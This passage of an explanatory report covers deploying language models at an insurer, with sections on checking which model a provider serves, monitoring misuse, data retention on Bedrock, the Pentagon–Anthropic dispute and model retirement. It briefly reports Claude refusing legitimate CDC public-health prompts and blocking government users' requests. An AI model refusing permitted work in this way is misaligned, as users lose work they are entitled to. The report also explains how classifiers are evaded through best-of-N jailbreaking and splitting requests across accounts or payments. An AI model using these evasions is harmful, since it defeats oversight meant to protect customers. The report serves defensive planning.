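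Recording a commitment to these numbers is quick. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that it took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama 2 7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof. However, a fingerprint shows only that the right model could process the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the right model over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this leaves no reason to cheat, since the provider still has to run the expensive model. But their own figures show that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so the provider may still save something by cheating.

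Remote attestation can also cover the weights, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that it doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, two of the three chip types Anthropic was running Claude on in 2025.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider rewrites the model's calculation as equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without seeing the weights.

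Most of the computing time goes into producing the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes. They also list a much faster commercial system, Attestable, which reportedly runs Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed a 300-token summary would take about six seconds, which a claims handler could tolerate. Xia and colleagues caution that the systems' figures aren't directly comparable, because their security levels and settings differ.

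Providers can save time by proving only a random part of the calculation. In an experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), this took 22% as long as a full proof, but a single faulty part had only a one in nine chance of being checked. Song's prototype for closed models also checks samples. With its default settings, it would expose a provider that switched to a much cheaper model for the whole answer, but a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass.

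| Check | Who can use it | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Anyone who holds the file | The file is an exact copy | Whether it works well, and what a remote server runs |
| Statistical test | Any customer with reference answers | No detectable difference on the tested prompts | Exact weights, untested prompts and billing |
| Activation commitment | A verifier with the weights, if the provider cooperates | The right model could process this text | Whether that model wrote the text |
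| Attestation | A customer whose provider offers it | The machine loaded the expected software and, if measured, weights | Attacks on the hardware, and faults in the approved software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone, if the provider produces it | The committed model did the proved calculation | Whether the committed model is the one advertised |

The last entry in the table matters most for closed models. A commitment would stop a provider from secretly changing the weights later. But if the provider had committed to a cheaper model from the start, every proof would still be valid. So someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor, has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

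### Why sampling can detect drift but not identity

The equality test needs trustworthy answers from M∗. For an open-weight model, the insurer can download the weights and generate them. For a closed model, its only source may be the API it wants to check, so it can only compare the API's answers now with those it saved earlier. If D is a true mathematical distance, the triangle inequality shows what this leaves out:

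D(S_now, M∗) ≤ D(S_now, S_start) + D(S_start, M∗)

The insurer can estimate how much the service has changed since the start, D(S_now, S_start), but not how far the original service was from the contracted model, D(S_start, M∗). If the provider substituted another model on the first day and never changed it, the insurer's test would show no drift for years.

In some cases, the insurer could check the model against a second source. It could compare a reseller's answers with those from the creator's own API, as Zhang and colleagues did, or compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude from Anthropic. A difference would reveal a problem at one of the two sources, but not which one. Agreement would make it less likely that AWS had altered its copy, but it couldn't show that Anthropic was serving the model it had announced, because both copies come from Anthropic.

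Drift tests are still worth running. On the day it approves a model, the insurer could save ten answers to each of 25 prompts based on fictional claims, then run the same prompts every week and compare the new answers with the saved ones. If each weekly test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²), so the insurer should repeat any failed test with new samples before complaining to the provider. It should also spread the prompts through normal traffic, because a dishonest provider that recognised them could send only those to the approved model.

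Such a test would probably have missed the start of Anthropic's routing problem, when 0.8% of requests were affected and only about two of the 250 answers would have come from the wrong servers. At 16%, about 40 would have, which is easier to detect if the answers are noticeably different. Sticky routing makes these averages less reliable, since one customer might get almost no affected answers and another many.

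The insurer can't check its bill by sampling either. It can count the tokens in a visible summary but not those in the hidden reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning often uses more than ten times as many tokens as the answer. They describe a method called CoIn, in which the provider records a fingerprint of each hidden token in a structure that an auditor can check. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated counts in tests, but the insurer can't use it unless the provider agrees to keep those records.

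## Monitoring use and stopping a deployment

A weekly drift test can detect changes in the insurer's model, but it can't detect that a claims handler is using the assistant to forge medical evidence or that a stranger has stolen the API key. Somebody has to look at the requests to find such misuse.

Overseeing a running model requires being able to see what it does and to intervene, for example by blocking a request, suspending a user or shutting down the server. Neither ability is much use without the other. An IT department that can revoke the assistant's key but keeps no logs won't know when to revoke it. Conversely, Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national security agencies, has a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts but can't block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).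 Anthropic can't see the scores.

### What the insurer and the creator look for

The insurer monitors its assistant to learn whether the summaries are right and whether staff use it properly. The insurer knows that a handler in the motor department has no reason to open 300 health files, but the model's creator doesn't. The creator also can't tell when a fluent summary has left out the word "suspected".

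The creator mainly looks for people who use its model to harm others, for example by writing malware. It can compare traffic from thousands of customers, so it may recognise a jailbreak that the insurer has seen only once. It may also have to treat the insurer's own account as possibly compromised, since requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the insurer.

The table shows who can store the text of prompts and answers outside the insurer's application, and who can intervene. In every arrangement, the insurer can also log what its own application sends and receives, and can stop sending requests.

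| Arrangement | Who can store the text, and for how long | Who can slow, block or suspend use |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Creator's own service | Creator; at Anthropic, normally at least 30 days for its most capable models, and as agreed for others | Creator |
| (b) Creator-run, bought through a hyperscaler | Creator, on the same terms for Claude Platform on AWS | Creator; the hyperscaler can refuse the login |
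| (c) Hyperscaler-run | Hyperscaler; on Bedrock, from no time to 30 days, depending on the model | Hyperscaler |
| (d) Open weights run by the deployer | Deployer, for as long as it chooses | Deployer; the owner of any rented machines can cut them off |
| (e) Closed weights on the deployer's hardware | Deployer, unless the contract also sends logs to the creator | Deployer; the creator, while the machine depends on its checks |

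Bedrock's data-retention terms vary by model. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models only if a classifier has flagged it, and exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this retention. For any model, AWS may store and review images that its systems mistake for child sexual abuse material, which could include an insurer's photographs of injured children.

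AWS sends questions about suspected abuse to the email address on the customer's account, so someone at the insurer has to read that mailbox to avoid a suspension.

### The insurer's own controls

For each request, the assistant should log the time, the handler, the claim number, the model name in the response and any tool the model called. These records are enough to investigate most misuse by staff. If the insurer also keeps the text, the log becomes a second collection of medical letters, so the insurer should let fewer people see it and delete it sooner. The insurer can't rely on the provider to keep the logs, because a provider may delete its copy after 30 days and the insurer would need six months of logs if the assistant ever became high-risk under the AI Act.

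Anomaly detection means comparing current use with a normal pattern. Suppose handlers average 40 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the insurer checks anyone who makes more than 70. If daily counts follow a bell curve, honest handlers will exceed this limit on about 0.135% of days. With 500 handlers and 250 working days, that makes about 169 false alarms a year, or about three a week, which one person can check. Real workloads are less regular, and a hailstorm can double every motor handler's requests overnight, so the insurer should also compare each handler with colleagues on the same day.

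Detecting a stolen key requires a different check, because the thief's requests never pass through the assistant. The insurer can compare the number of requests the assistant sent with the number the provider billed. If the assistant sent 40,000 last week and the provider billed 52,000, something else is using the key. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, can find their activity in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log that their security staff may already watch.

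For actions with serious consequences, such as payments, monitoring afterwards is too late. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends a procedure for AI agents doing security work, and the same procedure would suit payments. Before carrying out each action the model proposes, the application compares it with the approved scope. It refuses unauthorised actions and holds ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them. It should also "fail closed", meaning it takes no action if the reviewer is unavailable.

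If the insurer let the assistant pay claims of up to €200 without approval, an attacker who manipulated it could split €5,000 into 25 payments. The insurer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. It also has to decide in advance who may shut the assistant down at night, and test the shutdown procedure. Revoking the API key stops new requests, but payments already waiting at the bank will still go out.

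### Why one request is often not enough

A classifier that judges each request separately makes too many mistakes for an operator to suspend customers after a single flag. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and an ordinary customer sends 200 requests a week. The chance of at least one false flag that week is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the operator suspended every customer after the first flag, it would soon lose most of its customers. If it waited for five flags in a week, only about two in a million ordinary customers would be suspended that week.

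An attacker may still reach it easily. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Even if the classifier flagged only 10% of them, 200 variations would produce about 20 flags.

The invented figures are calculated as if false flags were independent. In practice, false flags cluster, because a security analyst or a handler who specialises in poisoning cases will set off the same classifier every day. This is a good reason for a person to review the requests before the operator suspends anyone.

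An operator can count flags without keeping any text, but harder cases require stored text or at least some record of the content. If the attacker spread the 200 variations over 50 accounts, each account would get less than one flag on average, and the operator could connect the accounts only by noticing that their prompts were similar.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards

OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models combine most of these mechanisms. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. Automated systems monitor API traffic to models with either rating for suspicious activity. If the activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to these models, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`.

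Suppose the insurer's 12 security analysts use GPT-5.6 Cyber to look for weaknesses in the claims assistant, and one analyst's tests exceed the threshold. OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, and all 12 analysts would then lose access for seven days unless an appeal succeeds sooner. The claims assistant should keep working if it uses a model without these safeguards.

The insurer can limit the damage by sending a `safety_identifier`, a code unique to each end user, with each request. The code could be random instead of the analyst's name. OpenAI can then suspend the one analyst, after human review and warnings, while the other 11 keep their access. The insurer has to set this up beforehand, because OpenAI can't tell the analysts apart if their requests carry only the same key.

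The identifier works less well if the customer is dishonest, because it could be replaced with an invented one for every request. OpenAI can still suspend that customer's whole organisation.

Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts and answers. The same thresholds and suspensions apply to them, but OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it probably has to act while a request is running because it can't review the text later. ZDR customers therefore get more privacy but probably more interruptions. Since the thresholds still apply, OpenAI must be keeping some record of flagged activity, even if it doesn't keep the text.

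OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they may flag legitimate security work. It runs an approval programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for people who do such work. Approval covers a particular person or service, project and model. It doesn't automatically include ZDR, so an insurer whose security team needs both has to arrange them separately.

### Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

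The hardest disputes arise when the creator wants to monitor a model that another company runs. Bedrock customers had been able to use Claude without Anthropic seeing their prompts. This changed for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which launched on 9 June 2026. AWS announced that Anthropic required all traffic to both models to be retained for 30 days, and that it also required human review.

To use Fable 5, a customer had to change a Bedrock setting to `provider_data_share`, which AWS's documentation at the time listed as the only mode allowed for the model. AWS warned in its launch post that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Earlier Claude models kept their existing terms, and a customer's prompts went to Anthropic only if someone with access to the customer's account changed the setting.

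Anthropic applies its policy to "Covered Models", whose capabilities it considers a large enough step up to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, and the policy applies on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the policy exists because some misuse, such as best-of-N jailbreaking or state-sponsored espionage, becomes visible only across many requests.

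On Anthropic's own service, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system has flagged one, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

The terms on Bedrock have since changed. According to its current documentation, AWS doesn't share prompts or answers with model creators. Fable now requires a mode called `aws_review`, which keeps the text and any human review within AWS. The documentation doesn't date the change, but on 2 September ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that AWS had removed a reference to the agreement governing data transfers to Anthropic. This suggests that the change took effect around then.

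| | June 2026 | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mode that Fable requires | `provider_data_share` | `aws_review` |
| Who receives the stored text | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who may review it | Anthropic | AWS |
| How long | 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Existing terms | Existing terms; no retention for Opus 4.8 |

The companies' documents still don't match exactly. Anthropic requires retention for "at least" 30 days, while AWS promises "up to" 30. The two agree only if AWS deletes everything on the thirtieth day. AWS's page on abuse detection limits human review to flagged traffic, but its page on retention allows review of any request to Fable. An insurer sending medical letters should ask AWS which of these applies.

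### Setting the retention mode

Bedrock orders its modes from `none`, the strictest, through `default` and `aws_review` to `provider_data_share`. Each model has a minimum mode, and a request fails if the customer's setting is stricter. If the insurer sets its account to `none`, the claims assistant can still use Opus 4.8 but not Fable. A more permissive setting doesn't cause AWS to store prompts sent to Opus 4.8.

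The insurer could test Fable on invented claims by creating a separate project with the setting `aws_review` and leaving the rest of the account at `none`. This works on only one of Bedrock's two API endpoints, because the other has no projects. An organisation-wide policy can prevent employees from choosing a more permissive mode elsewhere. The setting applies to one AWS region at a time, and if Bedrock sends a request to another region, AWS stores the text there. A European insurer should therefore check both where its requests go and how long AWS keeps them.

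Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June can leave it in place, and Fable will still work. AWS now calls the mode "legacy" and recommends `aws_review` instead. The insurer should follow that advice, because the old setting still gives AWS permission to share the text, which AWS doesn't currently use and nobody needs.

### Did the change end Bedrock's neutrality?

Securosis, a security research firm, objected to the June terms within days. It argued that Bedrock's main value was its neutral position between companies and model creators, and that without this neutrality Bedrock was Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Regulated companies had chosen Bedrock specifically so that the model's creator would not receive their data.

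It also identified practical problems. AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the text would be stored, and Anthropic said it stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text on AWS's machines. Even then, customers would have had to add Anthropic to their lists of companies that process personal data and perhaps amend their contracts. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command, and existing security tools might not detect the change. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning on data sharing, but the policy for blocking it came later.

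The main objection was right about the June terms but is now mostly out of date, because AWS no longer passes the text to Anthropic. One supporting argument was weaker from the start. Securosis worried that US authorities could demand data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that American companies hold abroad. AWS is also an American company, so its European customers already faced that risk, though sending the text to Anthropic would have given the authorities a second company to demand it from.

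Securosis's complaint about the lack of warning has held up better. AWS introduced a major change in data handling alongside a popular new model, leaving security teams no time to prepare. Anthropic can designate more Covered Models at any time. An insurer that promises claimants that nobody outside the company stores their letters has to recheck that promise whenever it changes models, even if it stays on Bedrock.

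### What creator monitoring needs

The strongest evidence for monitoring across accounts is the kind of attack it is meant to catch. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it with credentials stolen from business customers. Those customers benefit directly if Anthropic notices the theft. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it found only because it had kept text for 30 days, so outsiders can't judge whether keeping text for seven days, or keeping only risk scores, would have worked nearly as well.

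Anthropic accepts review by AWS on Bedrock, which also suggests that the creator doesn't have to hold the data. However, an attacker could split the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, and neither company would see all of it.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in early September, goes further. Eligible customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read any of the data. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

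This would suit the insurer, whose staff already have permission to read medical letters. It protects well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the insurer wants to catch both, but less well against a customer that is itself the attacker and would ignore the warnings. Anthropic partly addresses this by limiting eligibility, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers on the interim ZDR arrangement.

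That interim arrangement lets eligible customers use Fable without retention while Anthropic introduces the new system in phases. It runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. Anthropic was aiming to make the new system broadly available in the autumn, and the customer's cloud provider charges for the storage it uses. Anthropic can withdraw the ZDR arrangement, including in response to misuse, so the insurer shouldn't build a permanent service that depends on it.

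### The Pentagon and the power to intervene

A creator that can stop misuse can also stop a use that the customer considers legitimate. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. The error was ordinary and fixable, but the CDC needed help from the model's creator, Anthropic, which worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work.

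The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned deliberate restrictions in the company's contract terms, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

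A Pentagon memo argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, relying on evidence that the government had not rebutted. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't access it, alter it, shut it down or view the prompts. The delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any replacement before approving it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the ban on autonomous warfare, which was only a contract term. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge found that the designation was unlawful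 retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader supply chain law from 2018. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

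Anthropic gave evidence that it had no "kill switch". The majority responded that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read the law as not requiring a bad motive.

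Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute's language, with words such as "sabotage", covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts disagreed less about the technology than the outcomes suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. The majority's point about new versions and the finding that Anthropic can't access or change a delivered copy are both accurate. But the majority's point applies to every creator of a closed model, since all of them train the next version. It therefore does little to show that one creator is more dangerous than another, though it is a good reason for a customer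 to have a second supplier.

Supporters of the Pentagon put more weight on the contract itself. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern is fair, since an army has to plan around its tools. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government can decline to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

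The D.C. designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

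An ordinary customer of Anthropic's own service is more exposed to intervention by Anthropic than the Pentagon was, because Anthropic runs the model and can tighten a classifier or suspend an account while the customer is working. On Bedrock, Anthropic would need AWS to act. The insurer is unlikely to want anything Anthropic forbids, but a mistaken suspension would still stop its assistant, so the insurer needs to know how to appeal and what its handlers will do in the meantime.

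### Open weights without a creator watching

If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's creator does not monitor the prompts and cannot suspend the insurer's use. The insurer can log everything, including the numbers the model computes internally, and run a safeguard classifier with rules that suit its work. The classifier could allow detailed descriptions of poisoning in a claim file but flag a request to invent a diagnosis.

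An insurer that runs the model on its own server can't compare its traffic with anyone else's. If an attacker tries the same hidden instruction on 50 insurers, the provider of a shared service might notice the pattern, while each insurer with its own server sees only one odd document. Insurers could exchange examples of attacks, with claimants' details removed, but somebody has to organise the exchange and the companies have to take part.

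Hosting open weights on rented infrastructure gives the provider some control over their use. AWS can suspend a customer who misuses gpt-oss on Bedrock, although it exempts these models from the data retention it applies to OpenAI's closed models. A company that only rents out GPU servers may never look at the prompts, but it can close a customer's account if it receives a complaint about attacks coming from its machines.

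If criminals run the weights on their own hardware, none of these controls remains, because only the criminals can read the logs. Detection then depends on the victims and the companies around them, such as a bank that notices strange transfers, an email provider that blocks a wave of phishing messages, or an insurer that recognises the same broken wrist in six claims.

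## Retiring a model

Operators also retire models that nobody has misused. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires older models to free capacity for new ones, and customers have to move to another model by the date it sets. If the insurer runs open weights, nobody sets a date, so the risk is that an old model keeps running after everyone has stopped maintaining it.

### Legacy, deprecated, retired and deleted

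A legacy model still works, but its creator no longer updates it. A deprecated model also still works, but the operator has announced its withdrawal, usually with a date. After retirement, requests to the model fail. Deleting a model also destroys its weights.

Companies use these words differently. The table sets the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft beside those in AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

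| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS | Microsoft's documentation | Microsoft's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In normal service | Active | Active | Active | Generally available | `GenerallyAvailable` |
| Works, but the operator is withdrawing it | Deprecated | Deprecated | Legacy | Deprecated | `Deprecating` |
| Requests fail | Retired | Shutdown | End-of-Life | Retired | `Deprecated` |

"Legacy" is a more urgent warning on Bedrock than at Anthropic, where a legacy model may not have a retirement date yet. Microsoft's documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works for existing customers, but in its API the status `Deprecated` means that Microsoft has already retired the model. If the insurer wrote a script to warn its staff when the status became `Deprecated`, the warning would arrive after the assistant had stopped working.

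The operator may still have the weights after any of these stages. For example, OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's creator.

### Current notice periods

The table gives the terms for planned retirements. The terms for Bedrock models launched before 7 September 2026 come from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and those for Google's models come from Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*. A preview is a model on trial release.

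| Service | Notice or lifetime | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months' notice; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Services that Anthropic operates | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | Requests fail |
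| Bedrock, earlier models | At least 12 months' availability and 6 months' notice | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Usually 18 months from launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end; 30 days' notice for previews | Some deployments switch to another model, others fail |
| Google Cloud | Typically a retirement date published at release | Requests fail |

Most new Bedrock models have the six-month period, and AWS states the period on each model's information card. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception because OpenAI's terms apply to it even on Bedrock.

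Microsoft's 18-month period no longer applies to its newest OpenAI models. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only about 12 months each. The period starts at the model's launch, so a customer that adopts a model late has less time to use it.

The same model can have different retirement dates depending on where and how it is deployed. Microsoft retired the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 for "Standard" deployments, which process data in a single region. The date for other Azure deployments was 1 October, according to an answer on Microsoft's Q&A site. OpenAI's API will serve that version until 14 January 2027. The insurer therefore has to look up the date for its own service, region and type of deployment.

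### Promised and actual notice

Anthropic has kept its promise on notice for planned retirements. Its 11 announcements between September 2024 and November 2026 gave 60 to 189 days' notice, with the longest for Claude Opus 3. But the six since December 2025 all gave 60 to 62 days, so customers should plan for 60 days.

OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on 11 December 2026, but only three months for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. It announced on 14 October 2026 that these would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's terms allow shorter notice for safety or compliance, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the company gave no reason. The last weeks of the notice period also fall over Christmas and New Year, when many companies avoid changing their software.

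AWS's record has a similar gap. Most entries in its list show six months between the start of the Legacy period and the end date, but the entries for Claude 3 Haiku in Zurich and São Paulo show only 31 days, from 13 October to 13 November 2026. AWS may have given those customers an earlier warning that isn't in the list.

Notice is also less useful if the customer doesn't know which model to move to. Microsoft normally names a replacement for a generally available model 90 to 120 days before retirement. On 6 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reported that 15 of the 29 models were generally available and that only nine of the 29 had a named replacement. At least six generally available models therefore had no named replacement with eight weeks or less until retirement.

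Providers can also postpone a retirement. On 14 September 2026, Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers who had hurried to finish by October got the news 18 days before the old deadline. Customers would be unwise to count on a postponement, and Microsoft rules out extensions altogether.

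Users of finished applications may get much less notice of a model's retirement than API customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised them plenty of notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. An insurer that buys a finished claims application should ask the vendor for a separate notice period, because the API's terms may not protect the application's users.

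### Withdrawal in an emergency

The normal notice periods don't apply if a model turns out to be dangerous or unlawful to offer. Microsoft may carry out an "emergency retirement" with shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. OpenAI also makes an exception for safety or compliance. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* included a promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the November version omits it.

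Anthropic states no exception to its 60-day notice period for retiring models, but its customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 on the day of the export control order in June.

These exceptions are reasonable. If a model started revealing other customers' data, six more months of service would make the damage worse. But the operator decides what counts as an emergency, and the customer usually can't check the evidence.

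The tested alternative in the insurer's exit plan should preferably come from another creator, because an order or flaw that affects the first model may affect every service that offers it, as the order against Fable 5 did. The plan should also cover the hours or days when no model is available and the handlers read the files themselves.

### Sixty days and a 90-day change cycle

Suppose the insurer uses Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's own API, and its rules require every new model to go through a 90-day cycle of testing, review and gradual introduction. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 instead.

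If the insurer starts its cycle on the day of the announcement, it finishes on 21 February, 30 days after the assistant stops working. To finish on time, it would have had to start by 24 October, before Anthropic's announcement.

The insurer can shorten the cycle by doing some of the work in parallel:

| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| 23 November to 4 December | Find every use of Opus 4.5 and adapt the requests to Opus 5.5 |
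| 7 to 18 December | Run the 400 old claims through both models while the reviewers check contracts and data protection |
| 21 December to 1 January | Examine the results, but change nothing over the holidays |
| 4 to 8 January | Send a tenth of the requests to Opus 5.5 |
| 11 to 15 January | Move all the handlers |
| 18 to 22 January | Keep Opus 4.5 ready as a fallback |

To find every use of Opus 4.5, the insurer can export usage data from Anthropic's console, broken down by API key and model. The claims assistant is easy to find, but an employee may also have connected the model to a spreadsheet. Both the dated name `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` and the shorter `claude-opus-4-5` will stop working.

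Changing the name in the code may not be enough. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026) lists four kinds of request that the previous model, Opus 5, accepted and Opus 5.5 rejects. One tries to turn off the model's "thinking", the reasoning it does before it answers, and another forces it to use a tool. Opus 5.5 also rejects requests that change the temperature, the setting for how randomly the model chooses its words. The insurer may well have lowered the temperature to make the summaries more consistent, and would have to rely on its written instructions instead.

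The insurer must save Opus 4.5's answers to the 400 claims before 22 January. After that date it can no longer generate new ones through Anthropic's API, so without the saved answers it couldn't check whether a fault noticed in February is new. It will also lose the option to roll back, so the plan leaves a week between the full move and the retirement.

The shorter plan's trial covers only 200 letters, a tenth of one week's 2,000, which is too few to reveal a rare fault. A longer trial would be better, but the insurer can run one only if it starts before the announcement.

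For newer models, Anthropic publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire them, usually a year after launch. For Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027. The insurer should count back its 90 days from that date and start testing possible successors by 24 June 2027, even if Anthropic hasn't announced a retirement by then.

Such a schedule takes up much of the time a model is available. Opus 4.5 will have been available for 424 days. If the insurer spent the first 90 days approving it, 334 days were left to use it, and the insurer should have been testing the successor for the last 90 of those, or more than a quarter of the time it used the model. Automating the routine tests would probably help more than asking Anthropic for an extension.

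The insurer also shouldn't rely on an email to start the process. In late November, Anthropic promised to email every affected customer. By early December, it promised this only for the Claude API and told customers on cloud platforms, including the platforms Anthropic runs, to check the retirement dates. Some services make this check easy to automate. For example, OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field that a program can read every night.

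### A standby model on Bedrock

AWS sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, so Opus 4.5 may stay available there for longer. In early November 2026, AWS had listed no end date for the model, and it promises at least six months' notice for models of that age. If AWS keeps to its terms, Opus 4.5 should stay on Bedrock until at least May 2027. Earlier Claude models also stayed on Bedrock longer than on Anthropic's own API. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026, but Bedrock customers can use it until 8 April 2027.

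An insurer that had tested Opus 4.5 on Bedrock could keep it there as a standby and finish its 90-day cycle without hurrying. However, once AWS moves a model to the Legacy stage, new customers can't start using it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. The insurer wouldn't normally use its standby, so the model could be unavailable when the main service fails.

The insurer can reduce this risk by sending the standby model a few test claims every week from the account and region it would use in an emergency. The tests also confirm that the login and data settings still work. AWS doesn't specify how much activity is enough, so sending only one automatic greeting every two weeks to save money would be risky.

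The extra months may also cost more, because the creator can raise the price of a model on the older terms after at least three months in the Legacy stage. Sonnet 4.5 enters this period on 8 January 2027. A standby on Bedrock gives the insurer time to migrate from one Claude model to another, but it won't help if a government order or a serious flaw removes the model from both services.

### Failure or automatic replacement

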